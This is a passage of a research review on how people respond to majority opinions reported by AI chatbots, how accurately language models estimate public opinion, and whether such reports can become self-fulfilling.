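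The researchers wrote four versions of every answer. In one scenario, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. The right advice is to keep counselling the family. The neutral version of the wrong advice was to stop persuading them if they don't agree. In the percentage version, 81% of ASHAs in the worker's block (the local administrative area) accept the family's decision and stop. In the third version, one ASHA at the worker's own health centre had stopped, and the fourth version cited health department guidelines. The researchers had invented the percentages and the guidelines, and they explained this to the workers afterwards.

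Some questions had a clear answer in the official training, such as when to give a newborn the BCG vaccine. In others, like the case of the resisting family, the official answer often clashes with conditions in the field. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version of the advice | Wrong advice followed: clear cases | Wrong advice followed: ambiguous cases | Right advice followed: clear cases | Right advice followed: ambiguous cases |
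|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 of 18 (56%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Percentage of ASHAs | 8 of 14 (57%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| One ASHA's story | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Health department | 1 of 11 (9%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |

In clear cases, the percentage made no difference to how often workers followed wrong advice. In ambiguous cases, they followed it 80% of the time when it included the percentage, against 53% for the neutral version. Informational influence predicts this pattern, but each figure is based on only 15 answers, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

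In the ambiguous cases, workers using the percentage version followed right advice less often than those using the neutral version, 71% of the time against 86%. If they were deferring to the 81%, they should have followed right advice more often. Taking all cases together, workers followed the percentage version 43 times out of 58 and the neutral version 39 times out of 58, a difference of 7 percentage points. With so few answers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to +23 points. Wadhwa and colleagues found that workers using the percentage version got worse at telling right advice from wrong in ambiguous cases, but that result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and was one of many comparisons.

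The study also doesn't quite test the effect of adding a majority to advice, because the neutral chatbot gave an instruction, while the percentage chatbot gave a statistic instead and left the worker to infer the instruction. The chatbots also had different names and pictures, with a robot for the neutral one and a group of ASHAs for the other. A worker who ignored the 81% might have been ignoring a majority, or might just have wanted to be told what to do.

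In the version with one colleague's story, workers followed 90% of wrong advice in clear cases. This is the most quotable number in the paper, but it isn't evidence about majorities. A single ASHA at the local health centre was apparently more convincing than 81% of ASHAs in the block. Workers explained in interviews that when they weren't sure, they assumed a colleague who knew villages like theirs must have a good reason, which is informational influence from a single person. One worker had never heard of the chatbot's wrong advice about a measles vaccine, and supposed it might be a recent update she hadn't been trained on. By contrast, workers rejected nearly all of the wrong advice in the health department version. Several said that the official style made them slow down and compare the answer with what they knew.

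The workers preferred the percentage chatbot to the neutral one in every direct comparison, but they did not clearly rely on it more.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that an AI might strengthen majority messages because a chatbot can seem like a colleague talking to you personally, whereas most messages in the 89 health trials were one-way. I find this plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. They used fixed mock-ups so that every worker would see the same text, which meant that workers couldn't have a conversation with the chatbot.

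### Telling a chatbot to show that others agree

A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did include real conversations. It recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

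The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts at random. With the basic prompt, the model only had to be as persuasive as it could. With the "norms" prompt, it had to show that other people agreed with the position, especially people similar or important to the participant. Other prompts required storytelling, moral arguments suited to the participant, or plenty of facts and evidence.

The prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Conversations with this information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points compared with the control group, while those with the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive, moved it by 8.3. The information prompt's average advantage over the basic one was 2.29 points. The next-best prompt's was 1.37, so the norms prompt's was at most that, or about 60% of the information prompt's advantage. Some prompts did worse than the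 basic one.

The comparison doesn't show that majorities have little persuasive effect when an AI cites them, because the models were free to mention majorities in every condition. A model told only to be persuasive may well tell people that most of Britain supports a policy, and a model told to use facts may cite a poll. If the conversations under all three prompts contained reports of public opinion, the differences between them show little about the effect of those reports.

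The norms prompt may also have left less room for facts, which may persuade more than talk about public support. Across prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. If that relationship is causal, a model that replaced five facts with talk about public support would lose 1.5 points, which that talk would have to make up. With only eight prompts, however, the relationship is uncertain. The estimated correlation was 0.76, but values from 0.05 to 0.99 were compatible with the data.

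So the study shows that a campaigner should ask a chatbot to argue from evidence rather than popularity. It shows much less about the effect on the woman who hears in passing that most residents support the speed limit. Isolating the effect of that sentence would have required telling some models to include a given poll figure and others never to mention what anyone else thinks, while keeping the rest of the argument the same.

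The experiment offers some support for the idea that conversation makes AI more persuasive. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. But the nine-minute conversations also left time for more arguments, which may explain some of the difference. Nobody knows whether people are more likely to follow a majority when an AI reports it in conversation than in a single message.

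### "Customers say"

Review summaries are probably the most common way people encounter an AI's account of what a crowd thinks. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took Amazon's summaries of customer reviews for four products, including a camera and a dog leash. They wrote a second version of each by hand with the judgments reversed, so that praise for the camera's fast autofocus became a complaint that it was slow. In the experiment, 278 Americans rated each product three times on five-point scales: first after reading its description, then after reading either the summary or four customer reviews, and then after reading the other.

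Ratings moved towards the AI's summary by 0.64 points on average, but the shift depended heavily on whether the summary was favourable and whether it came before or after the customer reviews. According to the fitted model, a negative summary lowered a participant's attitude to the product by about 1.5 points if it came before the reviews and by about 0.6 if it came after. A positive summary raised it by only 0.3 points before the reviews and 0.15 after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. The effect of the summary's position matters for AI reports in general, because shopping sites and search engines usually put the AI's summary at the top.

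These effects are large, but they can't be attributed to the majority, because changing "customers praise the autofocus" to "customers complain about the autofocus" changes two things at once. The reader learns that other buyers are unhappy and also that the camera is slow to focus. Someone who cared only about the camera would still have good reason to change the rating. A cleaner test would keep the complaint the same and change how many people made it, for instance from "a few customers" to "most customers". Some participants said they would have liked to see how the ratings were distributed, which is this kind of information.

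The same difficulty affects research on search engines. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, an experiment with 2,004 participants, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied whether a summary appeared, where on the page it was and which side of an issue it took. Because a summary that takes a side gives reasons for it, changing the stance also changes the argument. The experiment did not vary what share of people the summary reported as holding the view.

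Wang and colleagues came close to testing an AI against a group of people. When the AI summary and the reviews agreed, they had about equal influence. When they conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." But the reviews were four complete texts, some with vivid details such as a shutter that jammed in the middle of a paid photo shoot, while the summary was a single bland paragraph. People might have preferred the reviews whoever had written the summary, so the result doesn't clearly show that an AI source weakens the effect of a crowd.

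Participants also didn't seem to know how much the summaries had affected them. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, but the summary had moved their ratings more. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Some of these participants may not have been mistaken, because finding something helpful isn't the same as being influenced by it. Still, the Californians whom Nolan and colleagues surveyed seemed to underrate other people's influence in a similar way. It would be unwise to rely on people's own accounts of whether AI reports influence them.

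### When the AI systems are the crowd

Researchers could also put people in a group with several AI agents and measure whether they go along with the agents. Suppose 30 people gave an average of 25 cents to a charity, then saw the agents give generously, and then gave an average of a dollar. That fourfold increase would be much larger than anything the towel or energy experiments found.

The result would be hard to interpret, though, unless another group made the same two decisions without any agents. People may give more the second time they think about a charity, or once they understand what it does. With only 30 people, a few generous participants could also greatly affect the average.

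Even a much better version of this experiment would not show whether people follow a majority that an AI reports. An AI that reports a majority makes a claim about people who are elsewhere, and that claim is true or false whether or not anyone believes it. Agents that pose as a group are themselves the majority, and the participant meets them directly, much as the students in Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment met the others in the room. The participant may follow them out of politeness or because of the pressure of the moment, and a sentence in a chatbot's answer would produce neither.

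A chatbot can report on a peer and also be presented as one. The Rajasthan chatbot that passed on a colleague's story was itself presented as a fellow ASHA, with a matching picture. Workers followed wrong advice more often in that version than in any other. If this is more than a coincidence, a chatbot that speaks as a member of the user's group may influence people more than one that describes the group from outside, even when both give the same information.

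### The missing experiment

For now, the most reasonable conclusion is that people respond to a majority when an AI reports it, and that the AI doesn't clearly strengthen or weaken the effect. The tally experiment by Govers and colleagues is decent evidence for the response itself. There is no good evidence that people would respond differently if a person reported the same figure. This conclusion is tentative because it rests mostly on the lack of a suitable comparison between AI and human reporters, so a moderately large difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

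The right comparison would have four groups, all reading the same short argument about, say, a local speed limit. Two groups would also read a true poll result about local opinion. Of the two groups that see the poll, one would get the text from a chatbot and the other from a named person or polling organisation, and the two groups that don't see it would be split the same way. The researchers should ask participants beforehand what they think most residents believe, which few of the health trials did. A follow-up a month later would also be worthwhile, to see whether any effect had lasted.

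One reason nobody has an answer yet may be that this experiment has to be large. A poll result reported by a person might move stated opinion by 0.3 standard deviations, which is within the range that the health review found for immediate responses to messages about vaccination. An experiment would need about 350 people in two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If the effect were a third larger when the source was an AI, detecting the extra 0.1 standard deviations with the same reliability would take about 12,500 people in four groups, because each of the four averages adds its own error. Asking for people's opinions at the start would reduce that number somewhat. None of the experiments on tallies, health advice or product summaries had anywhere near 12,500 participants, though Hackenburg and colleagues recruited six times that many.

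A website could also run the experiment without a survey. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) studies a suitable setting that doesn't involve AI, a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly in an everyday dispute and the platform eventually reveals the most popular verdict. The paper compares the judgments users posted before and after the reveal in more than 6,000 threads. This comparison can't fully isolate the verdict's effect, because people who comment late may differ from people who comment early. But a site could show the most popular verdict in every thread and randomly attribute it to a vote count in half of them and to an AI system's reading of the comments in the other half. If later commenters followed the verdict more often under one attribution than the other, the difference would be due to the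 source.

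## How accurate are AI reports of what people believe?

In most of the experiments on AI systems and majorities, the researchers chose the majority or made it up, as with the 81% of health workers in Rajasthan. A real assistant has to get its figure from a source, and any error in the figure misleads people who rely on it. The kind of error depends mostly on the source.

### Three routes to "most people think"

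A chatbot asked what Americans think about a carbon tax may search the web, find a survey and repeat the result. That result was true of some people at some time, so the typical mistake is to use an old figure or one about a different group. This could easily happen with the two American surveys on phone-checking.

A chatbot may instead summarise text it has been given, such as a few hundred comments on a newspaper's website. The typical mistake is to leave out minority opinions, because a short summary can't include everything and rare opinions are the easiest to drop.

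With neither a survey nor a text to work from, the model infers an answer from patterns in its training text, which includes reports of polls but also a great many columns, speeches and forum arguments about carbon taxes. The typical mistake is to give the views of people who write about carbon taxes as the views of the public. Few people ever write about carbon taxes, and those who do probably care about them more than most.

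A chatbot may also combine these routes in one answer. For example, it may find a national survey and then guess what young people think, without telling the user which part is the guess.

### When 85% should be 60%

Suppose 60% of a town's residents support a new speed limit and the rest oppose it, but a chatbot reports 85% support. Most residents support the limit in either case, but the report puts opposition at 15% instead of 40%. It implies that supporters outnumber opponents by almost six to one, when the actual ratio is three to two.

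If 60% of the town supports the limit, an opponent who works with five other residents has about an 8% chance of being the only opponent in the office. If 85% supported it, the chance would be 44%. An opponent who believes the chatbot's report could reasonably expect to be alone, when on average two of the five colleagues also oppose the limit. A test that checked only whether the chatbot had identified the majority would count this report as correct.

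For this reason, researchers usually compare all the percentages. A common measure is the total variation distance, the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers for the estimate to match the survey. It equals half the sum of the differences for all the answer options, ignoring their signs. For the speed limit, the distance is 25 points.

### Opinions that have moved

Outdated data alone can cause errors of this size. In 1996, 93% of Bangladeshis in an international survey thought that army rule was a fairly bad or very bad way to govern the country. In 2018, 61% did. An assistant that repeated the older figure in 2018 would have overstated disapproval by 32 percentage points, although most Bangladeshis still disapproved.

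*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,360 cases in which a survey had put the same question to the same country in two different years. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, predicted the percentages for each year. Where opinion had moved noticeably, a model's two predictions were both closer to the same year's survey result in 80 to 87% of cases. Each prediction was closer to the result for its own year in only 9 to 15%. Naming the year in the prompt helped little overall. The models tended to get the direction of larger shifts right but understated their size.

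Saha and colleagues had already excluded the quarter of questions on which each model did worst, so general ignorance doesn't explain this. A model whose picture of opinion barely changes may match the more recent survey, so it isn't necessarily long out of date. But opinion keeps changing after training ends.

### Asking for a percentage

The most direct test of inference is to ask a model for percentages and compare them with a good survey. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They asked GPT-4o mini how each of 20 groups had answered, such as conservative white women or moderate non-white men. On average, its estimate of a group's mean answer was off by 14.7% of the distance between the two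 most extreme options. On a yes-or-no question, that is about 15 percentage points, so the model might report a true 60% as 75% or 45%.

The error was 6.5 points larger for very conservative groups than for moderates, but only 1.3 points larger for very liberal ones. This could be because conservatives wrote less of the training text than their share of the population, though the study didn't test the cause. Race and gender made little difference to the error. A statistical model given only the question and the group explained about half the variation in GPT-4o mini's accuracy on questions the statistical model had not seen. A chatbot could in principle use such a model to warn people when its guess is likely to be poor.

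Tests of newer models have found smaller errors. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate Americans' answers to 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. The total variation distance between its estimates and the actual answers averaged 14 points, compared with 27 for splitting people evenly among the four options. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on recent European opinion surveys and found distances of about 6 points, and between 3 and 4 points on a set of new questions.

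These numbers don't measure progress directly, because the questions differed and the European test was probably easier. In that test, the models apparently started from a national figure and had to adjust it for each group, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have to find or guess the national figure first. In 14 to 20% of cases where a group really differed from the country as a whole, the models gave the national figure unchanged.

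Errors can be much larger when the subject is new. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared daily predictions from nine model set-ups during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five polls. In the polls, opinion of Kamala Harris was close to evenly split. All nine set-ups overpredicted the share with a favourable view, by 10 to 40%. The median prediction was about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo averaged over 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, usually 5 to 10%, and whether the predictions were too high or too low depended on the poll.

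The prompt asked how voters would answer an exit poll after the election, while most of the polls sampled a wider group before it. That difference could explain a gap of a few points, but is unlikely to explain one of 30. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of text about public reactions to Trump and much less about Harris as a candidate. They also suggest that the media and online communities in the training text may not resemble the electorate. Both explanations are guesses, but the second would be a clear case of models presenting the views of people who write as those of the public.

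### Polls of imagined people

Simulated polls, in which a model answers as one imagined person after another, produce a different error. When Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 20 times as a member of each group, the results were less accurate than the percentages it gave when asked directly in 77% of cases. The direct percentages were slightly too spread out across the options, so they tended to understate agreement. The simulated answers were too uniform, often with all 20 the same, and this error was about ten times as large.

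Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found the same uniformity in GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's name for the anonymous "they" in phrases like "they say".) The researchers gave the models 395 identities that combined sex, race, education and religion, and asked two questions from a 2020 American election survey, one about abortion and one about unauthorised immigrants. For each identity, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

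In 40% of the subgroups in the real survey, more than 95% of people gave the same answer on abortion. For GPT-4 and the largest Llama model, this was true of 80% of the subgroups. On immigration, the figures were 30% in the survey and close to 100% for the same two models. The true difference is probably greater, because the survey averaged only about 16 people per subgroup and small groups often agree by chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the models consistently overestimate how common a subgroup's main opinion is. This is the same kind of error as reporting 85% when the true figure is 60%, and it is often more extreme.

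The models could also misidentify the most common opinion. When the researchers gave GPT-4 no identity, its most likely answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, which half of the survey's respondents chose. When they gave it all four characteristics and combined the results for the subgroups, its most likely answer was to allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Only 23% of respondents had chosen that answer.

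Li and colleagues explain the uniformity with a short calculation. Suppose a share *p* of a group holds the main opinion, and a model gives that opinion with probability *q*. The chance that its answer matches a randomly chosen member is

*r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)*

If more than half of a group holds an opinion, a model that gives that opinion more often will match a randomly chosen member more often, so the best strategy for matching is to give it every time. In a group that is 60% in favour, a model that says "in favour" 60% of the time will match a member 52% of the time. A model that always says "in favour" will match 60% of the time, but a poll simulated with it will show 100% support.

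The calculation is right but doesn't apply to every stage of training. Models first learn to predict the next word of a text. The usual scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, so a model that exaggerated a 60% majority would score worse. The later stage, in which developers turn the model into a helpful assistant, is a more likely cause of the exaggeration. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three open models before and after this stage. When simulating respondents, the finished assistants were off by 37 to 46 points, compared with 25 to 27 points for the same models before this stage. Splitting people evenly among the options would have been more accurate than using the finished assistants. The assistants also made groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as different from each other as they are.

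Newer models have not clearly solved this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models, including GPT-6-sol, answer eight survey questions as 640 imagined people. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the models got the direction of the difference right in only 29 to 51. In the European test, where Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated percentages directly, they got about 80% of the directions right, counting an answer that stayed at the national figure as half right. The surveys differed, but this gap would be expected if models can estimate opinions more accurately than they can simulate the people who hold them.

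Asking a chatbot for a figure is the better method. But many reports are passing remarks that "most people" do or think something, made in reply to a question about something else. None of these tests scored such remarks, so the error rates for requested percentages may not apply to them.

### A majority on either side

People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B for a similar effect, using four stories from a 1977 experiment with students. In one, a professor lets a class vote on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three.

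Each model played 40 undergraduates, who differed in name, gender and nationality. When the models could choose freely, they often picked the same option for all 40, so there was no second group for comparison. The researchers therefore ran every character once with each option assigned, and asked what percentage of people would agree with the assigned choice. If the assignment has no effect, the estimated support for working alone should be the same in both runs.

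With Claude 3 Opus, characters who had "chosen" to work alone put support for working alone at 60%, while those who had "chosen" teams put it at 40%, so each group estimated that most people shared its choice. GPT-4 showed almost no gap in this story (60.0% and 59.7%) but a 20-point gap in another. Across the four stories, the published gaps average about 8 points for GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, 14 for Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral, and 19 for the students in 1977.

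Nobody knows the true percentages, so the experiment can't show that a model overestimates support for its own side. It does show that some of the estimates are wrong, because when two estimates of the same percentage are 20 points apart, at least one must be off by 10 points or more. A person's own choice is at least a little evidence about what people choose, but a choice that a researcher has assigned to a character is not.

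The estimates also depended on the arguments in the prompt. In a story about whether to sign a form for a supermarket, Choi and colleagues gave the models reasons against the character's choice. Claude 3 Opus's gap went from 25 points to about 30 in the opposite direction. Asking it to reason before giving a number cut the gap to 7 points, but having GPT-4 reason and then reconsider raised its gap from 8 points to 25. These models date from early 2024 or earlier, and someone should repeat the experiment with current ones. If the result holds, a user who has argued against a speed limit may get a different account of what people in town think than a neighbour who argued for it.

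### What people think, or what they think others think

An AI's estimate can also accurately reflect what people think others believe, rather than what they believe themselves. Training text contains poll results, which report people's own views, and many remarks such as "nobody round here wants this", which describe what people believe about others. These second-order beliefs can be badly wrong, as the Saudi men's were.

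*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested whether models can estimate second-order beliefs. A Gallup survey in 125 countries had asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would do so. The researchers asked four models to predict the average answer to the second question. The figures below are errors in predicting *perceived* support, in percentage points.

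| Model | Given only the country's name | Also given actual support | Given all the country data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |

Claude's best result was about as good as an ordinary statistical regression's, although the regression needed survey data on perceptions from other countries. All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users. Those countries presumably contribute less training text, and a cheap substitute for a survey would be most useful there.

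GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were worse at estimating what people believed about others once they had the true level of support. They gave it too much weight, so their estimates moved towards what people would actually do. This suggests that some models don't distinguish these beliefs from actual behaviour very well, even when the prompt explains the difference.

Powdthavee and Geiger didn't test whether a model gives actual or perceived support when a user asks an ordinary question such as "How many Peruvians would pay to fight climate change?", but their data would make it easy to find out. In Peru the two figures are 37 points apart, so a model's answer would probably show which one it was closer to. The result may well depend on the topic. A model has plenty of text about actual opinion where newspapers often report polls, but mainly people's impressions of one another where nobody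 runs them. On topics without polls, where people most need an outside figure, a model's report would then repeat the group's pluralistic ignorance back to it.

### What a summary leaves out

When a system summarises opinions it is given, researchers can compare the summary with the originals. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did this for 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. They also asked each writer whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. They trained a smaller model on human ratings to score how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

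Every model scored lower with self-described minorities. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the larger gaps. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores.

People who say they are in a minority may be mistaken, so the researchers also used software to find unusual opinions. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. The two groups of people hardly overlapped. One person who claimed to be in a minority wrote only that it was unclear whether tariffs would do good or harm, which is a common view. Another person, who made the unusual argument that tariffs help to start conversations about race, did not claim to be in one.

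A summary can score lower and still be fair. If a tenth of the writers hold a view, an accurate summary will probably give it less space, and those writers may find less of their own opinion in it. The scoring model's judgments also correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). The evidence that summaries underrepresent minorities is reasonably consistent, but it doesn't show how often readers would misjudge a minority's size.

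Systems can also err in the other direction. Google DeepMind researchers built the Habermas Machine, which drafts consensus statements for divided groups. One language model writes several possible statements from the members' opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner by simulating an election. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

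*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the system's developers, reports that minority opinions had about as much weight in the statements after the first round as their share of the group. After the criticisms, they had more than their share, possibly because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. Some extra weight for the minority may be good in a statement that a group has to live with, but it would be wrong in a report of what the group thought beforehand. The written summaries in the experiment by Govers and colleagues had a similar fault, making lopsided threads look balanced.

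AI summaries do not always favour the majority. Whether they do depends on what the developers designed the system to do and on what people wrote. A count of opinions on each side would let readers correct for an error in either direction.

### What live search changes

Search lets a chatbot look for a survey when it would otherwise have to guess. It should help most with opinions that have changed since training, and it gives the user a source to check. The 2024 election study offers some evidence on whether search improves accuracy, because it ran several models both with and without internet access. The versions with access changed their predictions more often, but they were not consistently more accurate and still overpredicted Harris's popularity. Gemini 1.0 Pro with search was one of the two most accurate set-ups, but it can't be compared with the version without search, which refused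 to answer.

This is weak evidence about current assistants, because the systems were early ones and the prompt asked for a prediction rather than the latest poll. A chatbot that looked up a Gallup poll from that week would presumably have done much better. The late-2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and GPT-6-sol measured direct estimates and simulated respondents. There seems to be no comparable test of how accurately such models report opinion when they can search.

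Even a very good search can only find surveys that someone has carried out. National polls on abortion or presidential candidates are easy to find. If a resident asks what people in their town think of a 20 mph limit, the search is more likely to turn up an argument on a local Facebook page, and the chatbot will summarise the views of the people who joined in.

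## Can a report of the majority view make itself true?

A *self-fulfilling report* is one that is false when the system makes it and becomes true because people react to it. Suppose a chatbot reports 85% support for a town's new speed limit when the real figure is 60%. If enough opponents changed their minds after reading the report, support could rise to 85%. Economists worried about this effect in forecasts and polls long before chatbots existed, and the experiments on it involve no AI.

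### A figure that stays correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish an accurate economic forecast. If people took a forecast seriously, they would act on it and change the outcome. A forecaster could adjust the forecast to allow for this reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered market prices, and Herbert Simon considered elections, where a poll might attract voters to the leader or to the candidate who is behind. Both found that if the outcome responds continuously to the published figure, there is always some figure that equals the outcome it causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a version of the argument that needs only school mathematics.

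The *response function* *R* gives the level of support, *R(r)*, that results after people react to a reported level *r*. If a report of 60% leaves support at 55%, then *R(60)* = 55. A *fixed point* is a reported level for which *R(r) = r*, so the report is still correct after people react to it.

Now draw a square, with the reported level along the bottom from 0 to 100% and the resulting level up the side. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where result and report are equal. At the left edge the report is 0%, and since support can't fall below 0%, the curve for *R* has to start on the diagonal or above it. At the right edge the report is 100%, and support can't rise above that, so the curve has to finish on the diagonal or below it. Nobody can draw such a curve without lifting the pencil unless it touches the diagonal somewhere. Wherever it touches, there is a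 fixed point. (Continuity is the condition that the pencil stays on the paper, meaning that a tiny change in the report never causes a sudden jump in the response.)

A report makes itself true only if it is a fixed point and differs from the level of support beforehand. If support is 50% and a report of 50% leaves it there, the report is a fixed point, but it was already true.

### What the theorem leaves open

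There may be several fixed points, and some may be much worse than others. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI system predicts how likely a bank run is. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula the paper uses for their reaction, a prediction of 10%, 60% or 90% would be exactly right once readers had seen it. Depositors would presumably prefer 10%, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that prediction over the others.

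The 60% prediction is also unstable. By the same formula, a prediction of 70% gives the run a 71.8% chance, and a prediction of 50% gives it a 47.6% chance. If the newspaper published each new figure in turn, its prediction would drift up to 90% or down to 10%. The slope of *R* is the number of points by which the result changes for each extra point in the report. Near a fixed point, errors shrink from one report to the next if the slope is between −1 and 1, and grow if it is steeper.

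A correct forecast can exist even if a forecaster would never reach it by trial and error. Suppose a navigation app announces what share of drivers will take the bypass, and each extra percentage point in the announcement lowers the actual share by 1.2 points. Suppose also that an announcement of 50% would prove correct. If the app announces 52%, only 47.6% of drivers take the bypass. If it then announces 47.6%, 52.9% take it, and the errors keep growing with each correction. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 argument relied on such corrections eventually reaching the correct forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it.

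To pick the right figure without trial and error, a forecaster would have to know *R*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this is difficult because *R* depends on how much people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that when outcomes depend partly on chance, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

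The 1954 result therefore answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show how often a false report would come true, which depends mostly on how steep *R* is.

### How far opinion follows a poll

In an American survey from the winter of 2011 to 2012, researchers asked 234 people how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: reducing troop levels in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and financing elections with public money. After some unrelated questions, the researchers gave them a percentage of Americans who supposedly supported each policy, which they said came from an average of polls. A computer had picked each percentage at random between 20% and 80%. The researchers then asked the original questions again.

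Across that 60-point range, people's own support rose by 8.1 points, so each extra 10 points of reported support added about 1.35 points.

The rise was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing, and the last two were not statistically significant. Free trade didn't divide the parties, and more people had started out near 50 on it, so they may have had weaker views to defend. But with so few respondents, the differences between the three policies could be chance. The evidence about individuals is firmer. The fitted model implies that someone who started at exactly 50 would move by almost 19 points across the range, while someone who was already certain would hardly move.

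Suppose opinion on the speed limit responds with the average slope and has its fixed point at 50%. Then

*R(r) = 43.25 + 0.135r*

If a chatbot reports 60%, support becomes 43.25 + 8.1 = 51.35%. The false report has moved opinion by 1.35 points but is still wrong by 8.65. If the chatbot kept reporting 60%, support would stay at 51.35%. If it instead reported the new level correctly, support would fall to 50.18%, and after one more accurate report to 50.02%. A straight line with a slope below 1 crosses the diagonal, where support equals the reported figure, only once. So if support really was 50% to begin with, reporting any other figure can't make that figure true.

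The slope is uncertain, but not by enough to change this. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.06 to 0.21, and even the top of the interval for free trade is 0.37. An AI source might strengthen the response, but it would have to make the average effect more than seven times as strong for the slope to reach 1. A bigger worry is that the researchers measured opinion right after a single message. The effect may fade over weeks, or build up if people keep hearing the same thing.

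A vaguer report can make itself true more easily. If support were 49% and the slope were the same, a report of 60% would raise it to about 50.5%. The 60% figure would still be wrong, but "most residents support the limit" would have become true. This works only when opinion is already almost evenly divided. In this example, support would have to start above about 48.4%. The effect could still matter, because chatbots often write "most people" without a number, and elections and referendums are decided by which side gets more votes.

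### A walkout that depends on one person

Small errors can have far larger effects when people wait for one another to act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make them. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. This is a more exact version of Bicchieri's point that people differ in how many others they count as "enough".

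Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to walk out over a pay cut. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must walk out before they will. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. The first employee walks out, but the protest ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two people.

Now suppose an AI system that summarises staff messages wrongly reports that 60 people have walked out. Everyone with a threshold of 60 or less leaves, which makes 61 people. The employee with a threshold of 61 then sees 61 colleagues outside and joins them, followed by the employee with a threshold of 62, and so on until all 100 have left. The claim that at least 60 people had walked out was false when the system made it, but became true because people acted on it.

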